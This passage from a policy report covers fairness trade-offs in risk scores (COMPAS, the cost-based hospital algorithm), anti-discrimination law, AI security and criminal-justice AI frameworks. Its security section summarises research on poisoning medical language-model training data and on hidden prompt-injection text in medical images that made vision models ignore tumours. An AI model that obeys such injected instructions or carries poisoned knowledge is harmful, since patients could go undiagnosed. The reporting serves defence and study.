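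They also objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, and that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for pretrial defendants. The first objection is weak, because the gap grew when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags. The second is largely a criticism of Broward County, which was using the scores before trial.

The formula shows how both sides could be right. Suppose white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the same PPV and TPR as Black defendants. Their false positive rate would still have been only about 27%, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap.

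Chouldechova found that the gap remained even among defendants with few previous offences, including those facing only minor charges. Among people who were not arrested again, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

### When the measures must conflict

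When two groups have different base rates, a developer can equalise at most two of PPV, TPR and false positive rate across them. The only exceptions are a score that never wrongly flags anyone and a useless score that catches nobody.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities, with no cutoff. They considered three conditions:

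- the scores are accurate within each group, so that 40% of the people with a score of 0.4 have the outcome;
- people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups;
- people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome, and y the average score of people without it. If the scores are accurate, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

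px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = p(1 − x + y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold in both only if 1 − x + y = 0, so y = 0 and x = 1. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The result applies equally to a judge's own estimates of risk, so abandoning algorithms would not avoid it.

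Someone therefore has to decide which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates in the Broward County data while keeping predictive parity would make COMPAS miss about 70% of the Black defendants whom the police later arrested, up from 28%. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group.

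Equalizing error rates also has a drawback. Suppose a new tool gave both invented groups a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%. A flag would then be right 78% of the time in group A but only 60% of the time in group B. A court that detained everyone with a flag would detain people in group B on weaker evidence.

The best measure depends partly on what a flag does. If a flag adds 30 days in jail, people without the outcome in the original example would spend an average of 30 × (46.7% − 20%) = 8 more days in jail in group A than in the other group. In a hospital programme that offers a nurse's help, a wrong flag mostly wastes money, while a missed patient may become seriously ill, so it makes more sense to check whether the score finds the same share of sick people in each group.

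### Arrests as a measure of crime

All of these calculations count a new arrest as proof of a new crime and no new arrest as proof of good behaviour, but neither is reliable proof. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved only 46% of recorded violent crimes and 19% of recorded property crimes in 2015, and the police never learn of many other crimes.

Suppose that 500 people in each invented group reoffend, but the police catch all 500 in group A and only 300 in group B. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 30%, as in the table, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. Of the 700 people in group B with no recorded reoffense, 200 would in fact have reoffended. Nobody could discover this from the score and the arrest records alone.

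*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies this objection to COMPAS. It accepts that COMPAS predicts rearrest without bias, but argues that its predictions of reoffending are biased because social biases affect whom the police arrest. The Broward County data cannot show how large that bias is because they contain no record of undetected crimes.

The direction of the bias is also hard to know. There is ample evidence that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences, which officers mostly find by looking for them. Many researchers have therefore preferred to study arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether those arrests are a better guide to offending, using data on about 3.5 million violent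 incidents known to the police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016.

One study found that the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery. The main reason was that arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that the police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or that Black communities with a history of mistreatment may cooperate less with the police. For assault and robbery, arrest records could therefore make Black defendants look safer than they are, which is the opposite of the usual concern. The study covers only crimes known to the police with one victim and one offender, so its results cannot be used to correct arrest data in general.

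*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, recommends placing more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates. That would help with the part of a pretrial risk score that predicts missed court dates, but not the part that predicts new crime, for which no better record exists.

### Health costs as a measure of need

Hospitals can sometimes find a better measure. The best-known example is an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, including help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied it at a large academic hospital. The industry estimated that such tools assessed about 200 million Americans a year.

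The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, using insurance claims from the year before. Cost was a proxy label, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. It seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more and insurers already record costs. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

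The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and medical records. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the study, including how the hospital used the scores. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider whether they would benefit.

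At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had less well controlled illnesses than white patients with the same score, so the gap was not just a difference in how often doctors had diagnosed them.

The cause was unequal access to care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on white patients. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits but almost twice as many emergency visits. The algorithm correctly predicted that they would cost less than equally sick white patients, so it gave them lower priority.

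To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase came from the simulation, not from a real algorithm, though people sometimes quote it as the result of changing the algorithm's label.

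In a separate test of new labels, the researchers trained one model to predict total costs and another to predict the number of active chronic illnesses, using the same kind of data for both. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 27% under the illness model, a large improvement but well short of the simulated figure.

They took their findings to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the company and the researchers then built a version that combined predictions of cost and health. This version removed more than four-fifths of the bias, measured by how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

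### Why equal accuracy on a bad label does not help

The original algorithm would have passed a conventional fairness test. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

Improving the predictions would not have fixed this. An algorithm that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy all of the fairness measures above, and the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified would disappear. But if a Black patient with five illnesses and a white patient with four both cost $10,000, they would still get the same score. Each measure compares a prediction with its label, here cost, so it cannot detect a problem with the label itself.

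For this reason, the first stage of *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes checking whether the prediction target is a suitable stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. The number of diagnosed illnesses is an imperfect stand-in too, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. Hospitals can check it against blood tests and other measurements, but courts have no comparable way to check for unrecorded crimes.

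### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without justification. Disparate treatment would be hard to prove against COMPAS or the hospital algorithm because neither used race as an input, unlike some older clinical formulas that adjusted patients' results by race. Disparate impact fits both cases better, but the law recognises it only in some settings.

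Employment law has the clearest legal test for practices with unequal effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them, and Congress codified the principle in 1991. A worker must first show that an employer's practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the worker can win by identifying an effective, less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. If hospitals faced the same test, a model that predicts illness instead of cost would be a strong candidate for such an alternative.

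Criminal defendants have much less protection. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a law's unequal effects do not violate the Constitution unless the law has a discriminatory purpose. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), it upheld a death sentence despite a study showing large racial disparities in Georgia's use of the penalty, because the prisoner had not proved discrimination in his own case. A defendant who relied only on COMPAS's false positive rates would face the same obstacle.

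Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals and many courts and police forces. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but federal agencies extended the ban to disparate impact through regulations. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue under those regulations, so enforcement has since depended on the agencies.

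In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The federal employment regulator then decided to close workers' complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI regulations, which had applied to the police forces, courts and other bodies it funds. The repeal did not change the health department's separate regulations for hospitals.

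An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court without the government's help. State law can also fill some of the gap. In December 2025, for example, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. The federal retreat matters most where only a federal agency could act, such as against a state court that uses a risk score.

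The law also limits how organisations can correct unequal errors. Setting a different cutoff for each racial group could equalise false positive rates, but it would treat people differently because of their race. Congress banned separate cutoffs for employment tests in 1991, and a court that used them for bail would face a serious constitutional challenge. Replacing a bad label is legally safer because the new label applies to everyone.

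### Sensitive data and the EU's Article 4a

European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Its directive on racial equality covers health care, but generally not policing or criminal trials. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to take steps to find, prevent and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

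A provider cannot calculate false positive rates by ethnic group without knowing people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in the hospital algorithm only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

The European Union's original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the EU added Article 4a, which extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Legislators reasoned that a deployer's own actions can introduce bias, and that systems outside the high-risk tier can also discriminate. A hospital can now use ethnicity data to check a score it bought, which it may need to do if its patients differ from those in the provider's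 tests.

The permission is meant for exceptional cases, and an organisation that relies on it must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- protect the data with strong security and limits on reuse;
- restrict access to authorised people and keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
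- record why it needed the data.

The restriction on other parties could make independent checks harder, because a hospital may be unable to send patients' records to an outside auditor. Article 4a also cannot help a court that has never recorded defendants' ethnicity.

Article 4a took effect on 27 July 2026, but providers' duty to look for bias, like the other high-risk duties, does not yet apply. Article 4a states that it does not oblige the organisations it newly covers to look for bias. A hospital that suspects its score is unfair may investigate but does not have to.

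### Which measure the frameworks require

None of the main frameworks requires a particular fairness measure. The AI Act does not specify whether a provider should equalise false positive rates, achieve predictive parity or do something else. NIST's framework treats fairness as dependent on context, and the US federal rules direct agencies to assess effects on civil rights without specifying a test. Canada's directive requires departments to test for unintended bias but does not prescribe a method.

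New York City's hiring law comes closest, because it requires auditors to calculate the impact ratio, which compares selection rates but does not measure whether the tool's predictions are right. In the invented example, the score leaves 41.7% of group A and 65% of group B unflagged, a ratio of 0.64. The score would fail the four-fifths rule even if every prediction were correct, since the ratio would then be 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates hard to justify as a goal for predicting reoffending, and New York's law sets no minimum ratio.

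Lawmakers have good reasons not to impose one measure everywhere. Decisions about jail and decisions about extra nursing care require different priorities, and a law requiring equality on every measure would usually be impossible to obey. But the current rules let a provider choose whichever measure makes its product look best. For example, Northpointe could report predictive parity and omit the false positive rates.

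A more useful rule would require providers to publish the number of correct flags, wrong flags, missed cases and correct non-flags for each group. Anyone could then calculate the measures, as other researchers did after ProPublica released its data. Providers would also have to justify their choice of label, because the hospital algorithm would have looked fair to anyone who accepted cost as a measure of need.

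## Security: protecting systems and sensitive data

Tampering with the records behind a risk score can make the score wrong, even if its weights are published and its label is well chosen. Preventing such tampering is part of the security pillar, which covers confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data. In November 2026, hackers reportedly broke into the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that US police forces use to share information on warrants, fugitives and missing people (Greig, 2026, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*). The breach could affect anyone who has been arrested or reported missing (Sabin, 2026, *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*). Victims can't change a leaked arrest record or psychiatric diagnosis the way they can change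 a stolen password. Although the database is not an AI system, every AI vendor with access to records like these gives attackers another way to reach them.

Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed the data, the model or its output. An attacker who added a false conviction to a court's records could raise a defendant's pretrial risk score. Availability means that the system works when people need it. If a cyberattack disables a hospital's sepsis alarm, nurses may take the silence to mean that their patients are well.

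### Threats to AI systems

AI systems face the same threats as other software, along with some of their own:

- **Data poisoning:** an attacker corrupts the training data or, in model poisoning, a ready-made component that developers build on.
- **Adversarial examples:** an attacker alters an input, such as a scan, so that the model misreads it. The change may be too small for a person to notice.
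- **Prompt injection:** an attacker hides instructions in a document or image, and a language model follows them as if they came from its user.
- **Leaks through outside services:** a hospital or court sends sensitive records to an AI company, which may store them or suffer a breach.

A pretrial risk score that only adds up a few points is hardly exposed to the first three, because a clerk can check the sum by hand, but it is vulnerable through the court's records. General-purpose AI is exposed to all four.

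### Poisoned medical training data

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested data poisoning by inserting false medical articles written by AI into the Pile, a large collection of text that developers use to train language models. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with vaccine misinformation, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This changed only 0.001% of the training data but increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

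The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that the poisoned models did as well on standard benchmarks as they had before they were poisoned. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark results would therefore have had no warning that it was poisoned.

The researchers also tested a defence that checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. This filter caught about 92% of the harmful answers, and about four in five of its warnings were correct. However, such a filter can only check claims that its database covers, and clinicians may start to ignore it if one warning in five is false.

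The increase in harmful content was modest, and the experiment does not show that anyone has poisoned a medical model in practice. The risk is greatest for models trained on more web text than anyone can check. A hospital that trains a small model on its own records can at least find out who entered them.

### Hidden instructions in medical images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden instructions could make AI models overlook cancer. They used images of 18 confirmed, easily visible cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides.

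The researchers asked four general-purpose models to describe the images, with and without an added instruction to ignore the tumour. They put this instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it. In some images the writing was so faint or small that a person could easily miss it. They made 594 attacks in total.

| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed with an attack |
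|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint writing was much less effective against the two Claude models, but it worked about as well as obvious writing against the other two.

The researchers then tried three defences. They told each model to behave ethically, had a second copy check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation, and combined the two. For three of the models, none of these defences worked. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the attacks' success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. Clusmann and colleagues think the problem will be hard to fix because the attack exploits the models' basic function of following instructions in their input.

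All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist such attacks better. The study also used few images, all showing cancer, so it could not measure false alarms. Even without an attack, the models missed so many obvious tumours that no hospital could safely have relied on them alone. More accurate models could make an attack more dangerous if doctors trust them enough to stop checking their results.

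Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts double-check critical decisions. This should work if a radiologist examines the scan before reading the AI's description, because the tumour is still visible, but it would not help if the radiologist reads only the description.

Hospitals often receive images from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs, and may send them to an outside company for AI analysis. An attacker could alter an image at either stage without breaking into the AI model or the hospital. A hospital therefore needs to protect the whole route an image takes, including the parts that other organisations run.

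### Security duties in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires providers to give high-risk systems an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, and providers may achieve it with backups or fail-safe plans. For a sepsis alarm, a fail-safe could be a clear message that the alarm has stopped working, so nurses know to check patients themselves.

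Systems must also resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err, which probably include hidden instructions, though it does not mention prompt injection by name.

Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. For example, a reoffending score might lead to closer supervision of certain people, and so to more arrests for minor violations. If the system then learned from those arrests, it could rate similar people as even riskier. This feedback makes the data less reliable even though no attacker is involved.

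Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not define how much protection is appropriate. It leaves much of this to technical standards and benchmarks, most of which do not exist yet. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, also identifies a gap between the Act's legal terms and the language of machine-learning research, which the standards will need to bridge. The study by Alber and colleagues suggests that ordinary benchmarks may not reveal that someone has poisoned a model.

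### US law on medical devices

Congress added section 524B to US medical device law in December 2022. It applies to a "cyber device", which broadly means one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. According to Applus+ Laboratories' *FDA Guidance Update*, the manufacturer must provide:

- a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components;
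- a plan to monitor and fix vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale;
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

When someone discovers a flaw in widely used software, the manufacturer can use the list of components to quickly see which of its devices contain that software. But the list does not cover training data, so it would not help anyone trace poisoned data.

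Breaking these rules is illegal. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), manufacturers may also face claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the government. The FDA updated its advice on the rules in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026). The update mainly aligned the advice with new quality management regulations, and DLA Piper notes that the FDA used a procedure for minor changes and clarifications.

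Section 524B has two gaps. Its duties apply when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell a device, so hospitals may still be using older devices that never had to meet them. It also covers only medical devices, which could exclude software such as a score sold to hospitals for predicting costs. The hospital would still have to protect patients' records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but nobody would have to give it a list of the score's software components.

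### The FBI's policy for criminal justice data

The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy protects data such as criminal histories. It applies to everyone with access to the data, including private contractors, so a company that receives criminal records to calculate risk scores has to follow it.

The FBI released version 6.1 in June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) describes the changes to police forces and other agencies in the state. Among other things, the policy requires agencies to:

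- encrypt the data when it leaves a physically secure location;
- scan their systems for vulnerabilities at least once a month;
- report suspected incidents internally at once, without waiting for confirmation;
- train staff according to their role.

None of the changes described in the bulletin is specific to AI. The policy could help stop someone from stealing or altering a defendant's record, but encryption does not correct errors already in the record.

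Audits can also lag behind the rules. According to *CJIS Policy & Documents*, from the Texas Department of Public Safety, all Texas audits until 31 March 2027 will use a version of the CJIS policy from July 2024. This gives agencies time to adapt, but a clean audit does not show that an agency meets the current requirements.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were using AI agents with software originally built for authorised security testing. The agents work quickly and cheaply, search exhaustively and learn from failed attempts. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks put systems out of action.

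The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although future tools might be stealthier. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

The NCSC described attacks across several sectors and did not single out courts or hospitals, but its findings make the late start of the security duties harder to defend. Article 15 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, while an AI agent can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes. Hospitals and courts can fix such basic weaknesses without waiting for AI standards. Monthly scans and prompt updates would protect an AI system and the records around it.

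### When publishing detail helps attackers

Security can conflict with transparency. A hospital that publishes the exact software its drug pumps use also tells attackers which known flaws to try.

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise for security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the manufacturer, which gets time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. Section 524B requires manufacturers to plan for this process, as the industry guide MedDeviceGuide explains.

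Coordinated disclosure works best when an update can remove the flaw. Prompt injection may have no complete fix, so waiting for one before publishing could leave hospitals unaware of the danger for years. Clusmann and colleagues found no working defence for three of the four models, but they published their attacks anyway, hoping to encourage developers to build better defences. Publication also gave hospitals a reason to keep radiologists reading the scans themselves in the meantime.

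For routine information about a system, the compromise is to give the public less detail than regulators and auditors. The public can see the system's purpose, its vendor and its error rates for each group, which are of little use to an attacker. Regulators and auditors can also see network details, component lists and unfixed flaws, but must keep them confidential. An agency that wants to keep more from the public should have to explain to an independent reviewer what kind of attack the information would help. Otherwise, it could cite security to hide a poor test result.

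### When deleting data hides bias

Security can also conflict with fairness. Deleting sensitive data is often good security because hackers cannot steal data that a hospital no longer has. But a hospital that deletes patients' ethnicity can no longer check whether its risk score misses more sick patients in one ethnic group than in another. Removing ethnicity from the data does not remove the bias, as the cost-based hospital algorithm showed.

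Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias but requires them to delete it afterwards. Bias can return when a provider updates the model or a hospital's patient population changes, and the hospital would then need ethnicity data again.

As a workable compromise, a hospital can store ethnicity separately from medical records, under a code that only a small testing team can link to patients. To test the score, the team counts its correct and incorrect results for each group, then deletes the individual data. The hospital keeps these totals as evidence of how the score performed. It still has to repeat the test after a major update, because the old totals don't measure the updated model's performance.

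The team does not need data on every patient. Suppose it wants to estimate the share of sick patients in a group that the score misses, which we can call r, to within five percentage points. For a random sample and the usual 95% confidence level, the number of sick patients it needs from that group is roughly:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) ÷ 0.05²

The required sample is largest when r is 50%, at about 385 patients. A large hospital could test a sample of that size and leave everyone else's ethnicity out of the study. A small hospital may not have 385 sick patients from a minority group, but several hospitals that use the same score could combine their totals without sharing individual records. They would need to be careful with very small groups, because a table showing one missed case among three patients could reveal who the patient was.

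## Rules for AI in criminal justice

AI can affect a criminal case at every stage. A facial recognition match may lead officers to stop or arrest someone. Software may draft the report that a prosecutor reads before choosing charges. A pretrial risk score may influence whether the defendant waits for trial in jail, and similar scores can influence the sentence and parole date. In the Council on Criminal Justice's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, the research institute RAND found that the risks of complex AI lie mainly in enforcement, pretrial and sentencing decisions.

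An early mistake can also have larger effects at later stages. If a report wrongly states that a suspect threatened an officer, the prosecutor may add a charge, and that charge may then count against the defendant at the bail hearing and at sentencing.

### What the EU bans in policing

The EU AI Act bans the use of AI to predict crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police could not, for example, use AI to pick out likely burglars by nationality, debts and type of car. They may still use it to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime. The word "solely" leaves some room for evasion, because a developer could add a minor fact about each person and argue that the ban no longer applies.

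The Act also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. It allows three exceptions:

- searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder or rape, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

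Even then, a national law must permit the practice, and police need approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Police may search only for a specific person, although the cameras scan everyone who walks past.

Searching recorded footage is legal but high-risk. Police searching for a suspect this way will need approval within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That exception is large because it covers a typical search, such as a detective trying to identify a robber from a picture.

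### What the EU treats as high-risk

| Area | Main uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Policing | Estimating someone's risk of becoming a victim; lie detection; evaluating the reliability of evidence; estimating the risk of offending or reoffending; profiling people during an investigation |
| Courts | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case |
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; recognising emotions; inferring sensitive traits, such as ethnicity |

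Administrative tasks in the courts, such as removing names from judgments, do not count as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses also omits software that drafts police reports. Such a tool might qualify if its provider intended it to evaluate evidence, but one that only turns a recording into a narrative would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties, even though prosecutors and judges rely heavily on the resulting report.

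### The Council on Criminal Justice framework

The United States has no comparable law for state and local police and courts. The Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan policy organisation, has tried to fill the gap with voluntary guidance. Its AI task force includes police executives, AI developers, civil rights advocates and people who have been in prison.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) call for AI that is safe and reliable, confidential and secure, effective and helpful, fair and just, and democratic and accountable. Effectiveness is an important addition to the usual four pillars. The Council wants AI to outperform the alternatives or match them at lower cost, so a tool that does no harm but has no benefit would not meet the standard.

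The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) turns these principles into a procedure. Before choosing a product, an agency writes down the problem it wants to solve, why AI would solve it better than something else, and how it will measure success. It then screens the system with six questions. Does the system:

- decide whether to detain or sentence someone, without the possibility of substantial human review?
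- weaken a person's right to contest or appeal a decision?
- get around legal protections, such as due process?
- track people who are doing something lawful and constitutionally protected, such as protesting, or discourage them from doing it?
- select people by a protected characteristic, such as race, with unjustified discriminatory effects?
- systematically undermine human dignity, for example by publicly shaming people?

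If any answer is yes, the agency should not use the system unless it can remove the problem and document how. This rule is more flexible than the EU's bans, but it lets the agency that wants the tool decide whether it has fixed the problem.

The agency next considers how complex the system is and how it would change current practice. A decision about jail is always serious, but the Council asks whether AI would make it more or less risky than it is now.

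Risk is either low or substantial. It is probably substantial if any one of these is true: the system influences a decision such as a stop, arrest, bail ruling, sentence or parole; it processes sensitive personal data; it involves surveillance; or it could have an unjustified disparate impact. The Council deliberately set the threshold low, suggesting that on a scale of 1 to 10, substantial risk could start at 4.

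The agency also rates the tool's opportunity as low or substantial. It considers whether the tool improves on current practice, how good the evidence is, whether the community and users support it, and whether it is worth the cost. The Council gives less credit to efficiency gains that benefit the agency while other people bear the risk of errors.

The two ratings together determine what the agency should do:

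| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | **Careful implementation:** apply Level 1 and Level 2 safeguards, with written approval from the head of the agency | **Generally avoid:** do not proceed without considering alternatives that don't use AI |
| Low risk | **Standard deploy:** apply Level 1 safeguards | **Evaluate:** weigh costs and benefits first, then apply Level 1 safeguards if going ahead |

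Level 1 safeguards apply to every system. They include staff training, a public notice, a named official who is responsible for the system, a pilot, a record of each time staff override the output, and monitoring of results for different demographic groups.

Level 2 adds a legal analysis, a human rights impact assessment, and procedures for people to challenge a decision and learn how AI influenced it. Experts with no ties to the vendor or agency must test the system and publish the results. A committee from the affected communities should have real authority to raise concerns. The agency reassesses the system every year.

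The full version of the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) advises agencies to sign contracts that make vendors liable for errors and bar them from training models on agency data without written consent. If a vendor refuses, the Council advises agencies to look elsewhere or reconsider using AI.

### A pretrial risk score under the framework

A county court might consider a pretrial risk score that adds up points from a defendant's record, using published weights. The score should pass the six screening questions if a judge makes each decision and the defence can see and contest the inputs. A score with secret weights, like the one in *State v. Loomis*, would be harder to justify.

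The score is fairly simple. Anyone can trace the calculation, the same record always gives the same result, and the rules change only when someone revises them. Validating it is harder because defendants who stay in jail have no chance to miss court, so nobody can check whether the score was right about them.

The risk is substantial because the score influences pretrial detention. The opportunity has to be judged from local evidence. If a pilot found that judges using the score released more people without an increase in missed court dates, the score could belong under "careful implementation". If the score made no difference, the court should generally avoid it.

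The court would also have to study alternatives, such as texting defendants reminders of their hearings. If reminders worked just as well, the court could avoid jailing people based on a prediction.

The framework still leaves the hardest choices to the court, which must decide how large an improvement has to be and, as under the other frameworks, which fairness measure to use. A court that wants to use the score could choose a lenient measure of success, although independent testing and public results would make this easier to spot.

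### A tool that drafts police reports

Some police departments use AI to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. The tool makes no decision about anyone's liberty, so it would probably pass the screening. But it could fail the question about contesting decisions if the department deletes the first draft and the defence cannot tell which parts of the final report the AI wrote. Techdirt reports that this is often impossible to tell.

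The tool is much more complex than the risk score. It processes unclear speech, its wording can vary, and nobody can trace each sentence back through the model. The risk is also substantial because the report can influence charges and plea bargains.

The benefit of AI tools that draft police reports is less clear. When the National Policing Institute, a US research organisation, discussed these tools, the only peer-reviewed study had found no time savings, although the institute noted that the technology was still improving. In that study, the criminologist Ian Adams compared how long officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, took to file reports with and without a tool called Draft One. The tool saved no time because officers had to remove irrelevant details, correct mistakes and add missing facts. Most officers still thought it was faster.

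Under the framework, evidence matters more than that impression, so on these results a department should generally avoid the tool. A newer version might do better, and the rating could change if a pilot showed that reports had become quicker to write or more accurate. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) works through hypothetical uses of report-writing software and two other kinds of AI but does not rate any product or type of technology.

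A department could try to reduce the risk by limiting what officers use the tool for. The COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, described one department that used it only for minor incidents without arrests, after prosecutors advised caution. This sensibly limits the harm, but the drafts would still contain sensitive personal data, and a report of a minor argument could become important evidence if one of the people involved were later killed.

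### Limits of a voluntary framework

Like NIST's framework, the Council's is voluntary. The Council encourages users to adapt the steps to their circumstances and accepts that "frameworks alone are not sufficient to guarantee good outcomes." It leaves open who should provide technical help and how courts, legislatures or civil society should enforce good practice.

Small agencies would find the full process especially difficult. About three-quarters of US police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and they usually have few IT staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. An agency with 12 officers is unlikely to have a lawyer, a technical expert and a community committee to assess report-writing software.

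### Britain: the *Bridges* ruling and police guidance

England and Wales have no statute specific to police AI. The main court ruling is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff, where cameras had probably scanned his face while he was shopping and at a protest.

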